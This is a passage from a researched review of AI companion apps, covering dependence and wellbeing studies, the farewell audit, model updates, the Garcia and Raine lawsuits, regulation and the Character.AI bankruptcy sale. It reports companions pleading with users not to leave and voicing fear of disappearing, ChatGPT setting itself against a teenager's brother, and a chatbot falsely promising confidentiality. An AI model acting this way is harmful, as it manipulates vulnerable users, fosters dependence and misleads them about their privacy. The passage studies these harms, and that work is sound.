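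They applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after removing those that were purely role-play. Three to five people labelled each conversation message by message, and a label counted if most of them agreed.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations. The two most common were treating the AI as a real companion and telling it about one's private life, which most people would expect of anyone who uses such an app. Behaviour closer to dependence was rarer. In 16 conversations (14%), users turned to the AI itself for comfort, and in five they said they didn't need to talk to other people. The behaviours were also concentrated, with five conversations containing 61% of all the messages that showed any of them.

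Harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. It often occurred alongside the listed behaviours, but this overlap is partly by definition, because "dependency" is both a listed behaviour and one of the 35 harms. The individual cases are more informative. One woman told her AI partner she felt guilty for not making more time for him, after he had expressed support and admiration. Guilt played no measurable part in the 15-minute conversations with Jessie, so it may require a longer relationship.

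Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could detect each behaviour automatically. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged messages that are correct with the share of real cases found. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard of 0.70. The other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, are among the most worrying on the list. They occurred only six times in total, and the models missed every case.

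The passing scores would probably fall in everyday use. In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour, whereas in the full set of conversations only 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the behaviour is:

correct flags = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is how common the behaviour is, r is the share of real cases that the detector finds, and f is the share of other messages that it flags by mistake. The best detector for emotional dependence had an F1 of 0.784. If its two component scores were equal, r would be 0.784 and f about 0.054. With p at 0.014, about 17% of its flags would be correct. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult messages in the test. But they also chose the best of many set-ups by comparing them on the same conversations, which makes the scores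 higher than they would be on new ones.

A detector of this kind could help a company notice a user who needs a gentler response. But it checks the user's messages for signs of overreliance, so it can't show whether the companion caused that overreliance. A person can also become dependent on a companion that doesn't adapt to individual users.

### Scripted, acted or learned

A companion may say "Please don't leave" for at least three reasons. The company may have written the line or instructed the model to delay goodbyes. The model may be playing a character that someone described as jealous or needy. Or training on users' reactions may have favored such replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* does not identify the cause, and Hiniker and colleagues allow for both deliberate design and unintended effects of training.

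The suicide threat on Character.AI looks like role-play, since the character came from a novel about a disturbed man. Personas could also explain some of the farewell audit's results. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a line about grabbing someone's arm reads like romantic fiction. But user-written characters can't explain all of the results, because Replika offers a single companion of its own and still used the tactics in 31% of replies.

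Different evidence would point to each cause.

| Cause | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The same model with and without the company's instructions | Pleas stop when the instructions go |
| Acted | The same model playing a calm character and a jealous one | Only the jealous character pleads |
| Learned | The same character before and after training on users' reactions | Even a calm character pleads more after training |

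Outsiders can make the second comparison on any app that lets them write characters. The other two require the company's help or its internal records. The causes can also combine, for instance if a company trains on users' reactions and the jealous characters keep people on the app longest.

Whether the app adapts to the user is a separate matter, because a script can single out lonely people and a learned habit can apply to everyone. To test it, researchers could give some accounts a history of loneliness and others a busy social life, then send the same goodbye from all of them. They would need more conversations than the farewell audit collected. A standard rule of thumb for the number in each group is

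n ≈ 16·p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of pleading and d is the difference they want to detect. To tell a rate of 31% from one of 41%, they would need about 370 goodbyes in each group, nearly twice as many as the audit collected from each app.

A longer version would test the incentive argument more directly. Half of the accounts would stay whenever the companion asked them to, and half would always leave. If the companion still asked both groups to stay equally often after two months, it would not be learning which users it can persuade to stay. If it asked the first group more often, researchers could repeat the test with memory switched off to see whether stored notes caused the difference.

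A project at Carnegie Mellon University may produce such evidence. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that the team is reading court documents, because most conversations with chatbots are private, to see how relationships with them turned harmful. The team is also exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users with different characteristics, to learn which behaviours contribute to unhealthy attachment. Simulated users could say goodbye to a chatbot thousands of times without anyone being hurt, but they are more sycophantic than people and may be easier to keep talking.

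## Surveys, usage records and long-term follow-up

Some people have kept the same companion for more than a year, far longer than any trial has lasted. Researchers learn about them from surveys, donated chat histories and posts on online forums. These people chose their own companions, so the main difficulty is separating a companion's effects on its users from the traits of the people who chose it.

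### Confiding in Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, half of them for over a year. For a $20 bonus, 237 of them also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages, though they chose which conversations to share.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways because people's stated reasons for using a chatbot can be misleading. The first measure was whether people chose companionship as their main reason, and only 11.8% did. The second was whether they used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the chatbot they used most, and 51.0% did. The third was the share of a person's donated conversations that a model classified as companionship. On all three measures, companionship was associated with lower wellbeing,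 which the researchers scored using six survey questions on satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. On the first measure, the difference in wellbeing was about as large as that between single people and people with partners.

Participants also rated how willing they were to share personal thoughts and feelings with chatbots. The relevant part of the equation the researchers fitted is

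wellbeing = … − 0.28C + 0.08D − 0.38(C × D)

C is 1 for people who mainly wanted companionship and 0 for everyone else. D is willingness to confide, in standard deviations from the average. Among people who did not mainly want companionship, wellbeing was 0.08 higher for each standard deviation of willingness to confide. Among those who did, it was 0.30 lower for each standard deviation (0.08 − 0.38).

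That second figure depends on about 133 people, the 11.8% who chose companionship. When the researchers used people's descriptions of their chatbots instead, the effect was much smaller and no longer significant. The equivalent analysis of the donated chats did not produce a stable estimate.

The chats also suggest that low wellbeing may come before the confiding. Of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state already have low wellbeing when they start a chat, and they have more to confide.

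### Confidences that come back

Confiding in other people is usually associated with better wellbeing. The usual explanation, social penetration theory, is that people grow closer as they share personal information and learn about each other, and share more as they grow closer (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *How AI Companionship Develops*). Zhang and Zhao suggested to Stanford's news service (2026) that confiding in a chatbot works differently, partly because the chatbot can't share personal information in return as a person can.

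When a friend admits that she was once sacked for drinking, she tells you something you could use against her, which shows you that she trusts you. A companion can produce something that sounds like a confidence, such as "I get scared at night too", but an invented secret puts nothing at risk. This is the third complaint about reciprocity described earlier.

Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the lower wellbeing, and the survey didn't measure how much the chatbots revealed about themselves. The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, where people who spent a month discussing their own lives with a model ended up no better off emotionally than people who discussed policy.

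### People with few close ties

Zhang and colleagues found that the link between using chatbots mainly for companionship and lower wellbeing was no stronger among people with fewer close friends and relatives, although Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives the impression that companions are worst for them. The data were about 6.5 times more likely if the link was the same for everyone than if it varied with the number of close ties, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction. People with fewer close ties were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to confide in them.

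Using chatbots for company didn't make up for a lack of friends either. People with few close ties had lower wellbeing whether or not they used chatbots this way.

The number of close ties did matter for how intensively people used chatbots for any purpose. Heavier users had higher wellbeing overall, and the size of that link, with N as the number of close ties in standard deviations from the average, was

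link between intensity and wellbeing = 0.25 − 0.11N

It is 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average and 0.14 for people one standard deviation above. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends. The same numbers can equally mean that heavy use is associated with higher wellbeing mainly among people with few friends, which is nearly the opposite of the headline finding. Both interpretations are uncertain because the intensity score includes how people feel about their chatbots as well as how long they use them, and cheerful people may rate both their lives and their chatbots highly.

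Other one-off surveys give conflicting results on loneliness, perhaps because they compare different groups of people. In a survey of nearly 3,300 people reported by HCHE (2025), a health economics centre in Hamburg, those who had personal conversations with AI at least weekly were lonelier than those who never did. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not. Both results would make sense if lonely people are more likely to start using a companion, but how much they then use it matters less.

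### The same people, four times in a year

A one-off survey cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, so Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times, at four-month intervals. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one survey. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

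Repeated surveys let researchers compare two predictions. In the simplest version:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

The coefficient d should be above zero if lonely people turn to chatbots, and b should be above zero if chatbots make people lonelier. The model includes the term a × loneliness now because lonely people tend to stay lonely, and without it b would partly reflect that persistence.

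Some people may still be consistently lonelier than others and also use chatbots more, which would push b above zero even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers commonly address this by comparing each person with their own average. A shy man who scores equally high on both every time then contributes nothing to the estimate, which measures whether people become lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual.

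Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness.

| Measure | Loneliness predicted later chatbot use | Chatbot use predicted later loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader scale of social connection | Yes | No |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Chatbots might affect how isolated people feel without changing their wider sense of connection, but the result could also be a fluke, since it appears on one question and not on a more stable scale. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

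Comparing people with themselves over time rules out only causes that stay constant. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves abroad in March. By July she is talking to a chatbot in the evenings, and by November she feels the full loss of the friendship. Her answers would show chatbot use followed by loneliness, though the move caused both. The researchers found that events such as breakups, relocations and becoming a parent did not predict more chatbot use. This makes such explanations less likely, but their questions wouldn't cover a friend's departure or a slowly worsening depression.

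The four-month interval could also hide effects that come and go within weeks. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual for them, they were also lonelier at that survey. But neither predicted the other at surveys six or 12 months later.

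Fewer than half of Folk and Dunn's participants (979) completed all four surveys. If people whose lives improved were more likely to stop answering, those who remained would be lonelier than the full group.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with other people, even though 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked other people for help that they would normally have sought from AI. This suggests that a chatbot can make someone lonelier by answering questions a colleague would otherwise have answered, even if the user has no bond with it and it hasn't adapted to them. Some of the loneliness in Folk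 and Dunn's panel may have the same cause.

### Warming to an unfamiliar chatbot

Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people about their own AI companions, and 110 of them then talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. The results did not fit a simple pattern in which the bond grows as the companion learns about its user.

Participants at first saw Study Bot differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. How someone saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot.

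Much of the relationship seems to have come from the users themselves. Study Bot had talked to them only a few times, so months of adaptation can't explain their response to it. This agrees with the trials in which memory did little to make people like a companion more. But the participants already had companions, and newcomers might behave differently. People who answer the same questionnaire every week may also settle into habitual answers. And even users who saw the two chatbots in similar ways might not be equally upset to lose them, since they had much less to lose with Study Bot.

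### Counting signs of addiction

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 accounts of exchanges with AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and looked for signs of addiction using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's model. In that model, an addictive activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops and damages the rest of their life, and people who try to quit relapse.

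For romantic partners, the most notable signs were changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to people's lives was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). The researchers inferred every sign from what users posted, so the figure for coaches may be higher simply because people who want a coach are more likely to write about goals they are failing to meet.

Some of these signs are weak evidence of addiction. Friends ordinarily cheer each other up, so a good friend would also count as "mood modification". The researchers also relabelled one of Griffiths's signs, the need for ever larger amounts, as attachment to the chatbot, so simple fondness qualifies more easily. For the Character.AI forum, the largest of the seven, they included only posts above a popularity threshold, which dramatic stories probably pass more often than dull ones.

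Measurement problems are common in this field. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some scales of "AI dependence" may not distinguish emotional reliance from practical reliance, while others measure attachment rather than dependence. On the first kind of scale, a person who needs ChatGPT to write an email could score about the same as one who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it.

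*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review describes involvement as a wide spectrum. Shen (2026), who studies chatbot addiction, acknowledges critics who see too little evidence that it impairs people's lives, but warns against leaving real problems undiagnosed.

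Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell audit, thinks people form attachments to companions. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* sets out the four markers he uses: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, seeking comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from the relationship to get on with life. His evidence includes a study of 14 Replika users who fitted conversations into routines such as lunch or bedtime. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

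The two sides partly disagree about how much evidence is needed to show attachment. Even if De Freitas is right, his markers don't establish dependence, since a child who runs to a parent after a fall and then goes back to playing shows at least two of them. De Freitas also says attachment can make people more resilient. The best evidence of dependence is still the modest shift that Kirk and colleagues found under random assignment.

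### What users say they gain

Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, most of them romantic. The relationships grew out of using a chatbot for job applications, writing or advice at work, and none of the participants had set out to find a partner.

The users described feeling less lonely, managing their emotions better and working through trauma. Eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, and many saw this as a key reason an AI companion suited them. Five had human partners, and one said the companion had helped them become more social with people. A family therapist called the relationship the most healing they had ever had with anyone.

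Several participants valued a companion that adapts, though they wanted different kinds of adaptation. Some wrote detailed instructions about its personality. Others preferred to let its personality emerge through conversation and let it choose its own name. Participants also enjoyed resistance from the companion. Some counted being "called out" as a milestone, and others said that playful banter made the relationship feel more like a human one.

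The therapist's view directly counters Turkle's worry about deceit. The therapist said they could love the companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". They already accept the premise of the reciprocity argument, that the relationship is one-sided, and still find it worth having.

Researchers recruited these people largely through communities of enthusiasts, where people who had given up on a companion would be hard to find. The Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' broader sample also described emotional support and relief from loneliness, but some reported excessive use and withdrawal from other people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* similarly stresses that the effects depend heavily on context. Users' reports are good evidence that companions can comfort people, but weaker evidence that people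 are better off than they would have been without one, because nobody can observe their own life both with and without a companion.

### When the company changes the companion

Updates give researchers an unusual opportunity because a company changes thousands of companions on a date users didn't choose. De Freitas and his colleagues studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes, as Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering.

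| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Loss posts that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

The last column counts words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", not diagnoses, and only in posts that expressed an attachment-related loss. Some of the negative posts about ChatGPT probably came from people who missed a useful tool. But others wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", and the change was larger for Replika, which people use mainly for relationships. People who post on these forums are probably more involved than the average user.

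The study provides strong evidence that a company can hurt its users by changing a companion, even without manipulating anyone. It may even hurt them by improving the product in some respects. OpenAI had good reasons to want a less sycophantic model, and a few of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed preferred GPT-5, including one who praised a companion that was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Others lost the warmth along with the flattery, because both had been part of the same personality.

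Users have some collective power. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, after which OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. OpenAI then scheduled the model's final shutdown for 13 February 2026. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had introduced a deliberately designed ending for users' relationships with chatbots, so users grieve without closure.

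### Steering a companion and keeping it

Lee and colleagues surveyed 43 people about who influenced their relationship, and respondents ranked themselves first, then the companion, then the company. That may be accurate in daily life, since users write the instructions, correct behaviour they dislike and decide what the companion should remember. But about a third of the discussion the researchers analysed on one forum for AI relationships was about model changes and how to cope with them.

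Those ways of coping can be elaborate. Users keep records of milestones and conversations outside the app, and shorten them when they become too long for the model. They use "anchor words", phrases meant to restore the familiar personality after an update. Some transfer a companion's instructions and memories to another company's model, then find that its manner is different. Participants described Claude as nice but less spontaneous than their companion had been on GPT-4o, and Grok as something like a "frat boy".

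Some companions asked users to create memory documents or said they feared disappearing, which often made users feel closer to them. Whatever caused these appeals, the users took on the job of keeping the companion in existence.

One participant saved her companion's description of who he was. "I keep that document in case I need to remind him," she said. Partners in a long marriage may also remind each other of who they used to be. But her companion depended on her to keep his account of himself, and both of them depended on a company that could change his underlying model without asking either of them.

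## Court cases, regulators' findings and company records

A court can order a company to hand over material that outside researchers rarely see, such as the instructions behind a character, the notes stored about a user, and the tests used to choose which version of a model customers got. Lawsuits over AI companions have made little of this material public. Most of the available documents are complaints, which set out one side's allegations, and settlements, which end a dispute without deciding who was right. Regulators have established a few facts, mainly about privacy.

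### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot (The Sun Daily, *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*, 2026). In her complaint, she blamed the product's design and argued that the company had made its characters seem human, let children use them, and wanted their conversations as training data. She quoted chats in which a character based on a *Game of Thrones* heroine told Sewell it loved him and asked him to stay faithful.

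The chats are good evidence of relationship-seeking behaviour, since anyone can read them, but weaker evidence of adaptation, because the character might have said similar things to any user who flirted with it.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward, including the claim that the app was a defectively designed product. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish what the company had done.

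Garcia's suit did not go to trial. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Google, Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell audit). The defendants also settled four other cases. They did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days, ending in April, to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case.

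The settlement is little evidence for or against the claims, because companies settle both strong and weak cases. It also ended the best chance of a public trial about how Character.AI trained its characters and what it measured. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy filing generally halts private lawsuits against a company, so any suits still open probably stopped then.

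### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. The Raines include memory in the alleged defect. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through human-like shows of empathy, a readiness to agree, and a memory that was on by default and stored intimate details.

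In one exchange in the complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam chose to show, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still your friend". A friend who said this would be trying to come between the brothers. ChatGPT also presented its knowledge of Adam as proof of a bond. Memory might do harm in this way even if it doesn't make a companion more enjoyable.

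The exchange can't show whether stored notes affected the model's responses, since what Adam wrote in that conversation may have been enough to produce them. OpenAI could test this by running the same messages with memory switched off. Existing experiments only partly support the allegation. Notes often made models more sycophantic but hardly changed how adults in short trials felt about the models.

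The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, the company had a way to detect that a user was in danger, but the conversations continued.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards, in breach of OpenAI's terms. Neither the complaint nor the answer is a court finding, but both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then go back to producing messages that claim only it understands the user.

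### What regulators have asked and established

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that at the time of the order the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using the data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no working age checks.

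The authority did not find that Replika manipulated anyone or made anyone dependent. Data protection law still applies to adaptation, because a company can't adapt a companion to a user without processing information about her. The authority also opened a second investigation, into how Luka developed and trained the underlying model. That investigation is more relevant to the incentive argument.

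In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations. It was using its power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing the companies of wrongdoing.

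State attorneys general have come closest to challenging the financial incentive. In December 2025 a coalition of them wrote to makers of chatbots and companions, including Chai AI, Character Technologies, Luka, Nomi AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to a list published by the State of Connecticut. They asked the companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional replies before release, and to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", as quoted in The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. OpenAI replied that it shared their concerns and was reviewing the letter.

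This kind of separation might have helped with OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, though it would help less if safety staff saw only averages. The companies can decline the letter's request.

### Four definitions of the wrong

In the earlier worked example, a companion app learned to ask dependent users to stay when they said goodnight. Whether that is illegal depends on where the user lives.

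| Rule | Main approach | Does it reach adaptation or engagement training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain manipulation and exploitation | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and safety procedures | No |
| New York's companion law | Disclosure and safety procedures | No |
| China's draft measures of December 2025 | Bans designing for dependence | Yes, both |

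The EU's first ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The second covers exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

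A regulator need not prove that the company set out to distort anyone's choices, because an effect on behaviour is enough. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission accepted that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from human feedback without anyone intending it. The law can therefore cover a plea that a model learned in training. Harm is harder to prove, since a regulator would have to show what the pleas did to someone over months. The second ban's list of vulnerabilities also leaves out loneliness, so the ban would protect a 14-year-old but might not protect a lonely 40-year-old.

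California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its "adaptive, human-like responses" but doesn't limit how it adapts. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, but a companion's plea to a user who says goodnight isn't a violation. An earlier version of the bill would have covered such pleas. It required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement.

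New York's law, in force since November 2025, goes further in describing the product. Its definition of an AI companion includes keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction and encourage engagement, and asking emotional questions unprompted. A company whose product does all this has to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. It also needs a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of self-harm. Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), so a typical customer wouldn't reach the three-hour reminder even if they spent that time in one sitting.

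In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that treat dependence itself as a wrong. They would bar providers of human-like services from designing them to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. Providers would have to make it easy for users to leave, stop the service when asked, and get a user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations. A companion's plea for the user to stay would breach these rules even if it harmed nobody.

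One weakness of the draft is that a company that trains for retention and gets dependence as a by-product can say that dependence was never the goal. Another is that the draft requires providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence so that they can step in. To do this, a company must build the same detector that made the plea profitable in the worked example, and its other incentives will determine whether it uses the detector to trigger help or another plea.

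### Users who know it is a machine

Lawmakers who rely on disclosure seem to assume that users can look after themselves if they know they are talking to an AI. Many adults would agree, and would object to stronger rules because nobody has deceived them. The family therapist with an AI companion does not need a reminder every three hours that it is an AI, and might fairly resent a regulator who made the companion colder.

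This is a good argument against banning companions for adults but a poor defence of manipulation, since flattery swayed Cheng and colleagues' participants just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Kevin Roose, who reported on Setzer's death for the New York Times in 2024, wrote that the boy knew the character wasn't a real person. Users saw a notice above every chat saying that characters' words were made up.

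A more useful notice would describe what the company does, such as "This app chooses replies that keep people writing." A user probably doesn't know that, though she might find the reply just as hard to resist after reading it. She also can't tell who else will get the conversation just from knowing that she is talking to a machine.

### The sale of Character.AI

In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it sorts out its debts. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company then put its platform up for sale, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to people registered as minors.

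The Character.AI chat histories include conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged that user.

Some of these people had asked whether their chats were private. The chatbot told them it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without permission, according to the filing by the Justice Department's bankruptcy office that Smalley describes. The company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold. Nobody has shown that the company wrote the chatbot's line to draw out secrets, and a language model asked for reassurance will readily produce one like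 it. Still, anyone who believed the line confided on a false understanding, and the company now had those confidences to sell. None of this required adapting the line to any user. The supermarket in Peltu and Wilks's example would have ended up with a similar asset.

US bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal information if the sale is consistent with the privacy policy in force when it filed. Otherwise the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman, weigh the circumstances, and approve the sale only if nobody has shown that it would break other laws. The policy's date therefore matters in the case of Character.AI, which updated its policy on 1 July 2026 while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets". The Justice Department's office wanted the company to account for earlier versions and for how it had told users about the changes. *Keeping Kids Safe*, a statement from Oregon's justice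 department (Nguyen, 2026), reports that the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman and that the privacy expert Lucy Thompson took the role.

The first contract gave users little protection. Character.AI signed the $10 million deal on 16 November with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed three days earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's assurances about users' consent and its treatment of minors would expire when the sale closed. The contract also called for a court order shielding the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. The attorneys general who objected to its terms argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could sell the data on. In October, before the contract existed, a policy analyst had told Smalley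 that any buyer would be bound by that policy unless users agreed to a change.

The 42 attorneys general also alleged that Character.AI gave bidders information about its safety failures that it withheld from the court, the states and users. If so, prospective buyers have seen records that might help explain why the characters behaved as they did, but the families who sued and the researchers who audited the app have not.

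The auction improved the price and some of the terms. On 2 December, the Character.AI Team named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, is backing the buyer. Disney will separately pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. The court has not yet approved either deal. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around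 the end of the month.

The company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will run the platform and users will keep their characters. The price fits that description loosely at best. Even if the brand, the app and the models were worth nothing, $32 million for about 19 million adult US accounts would be roughly $1.70 per account, which is very little for either a customer or a record of their private conversations.

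The company now excludes under-18s' accounts and data from the sale. But the attorneys general object more broadly to the sale of any chats that users wrote as minors. A 19-year-old's account may hold what she told a character at 15, and the company's wording seems to allow the sale of those chats. Children who gave a false age when they signed up would also count as adults.

The risk scores have received too little attention. A company can use scores for signs of crisis to protect users, but the same scores also identify people who may be easiest to keep talking. The earlier terms included the scores and did not limit their use. There is no sign that the buyer intends to misuse them, and the company's December statement does not mention them.

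Bradbury (2026) points out in *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* that adult users can still request a copy of their data and delete their accounts. But if a user has talked to the same character for two years, deleting the history also deletes much of what made the character hers. She could load her copy into another company's model, as some ChatGPT users did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but then a second company would have her data.
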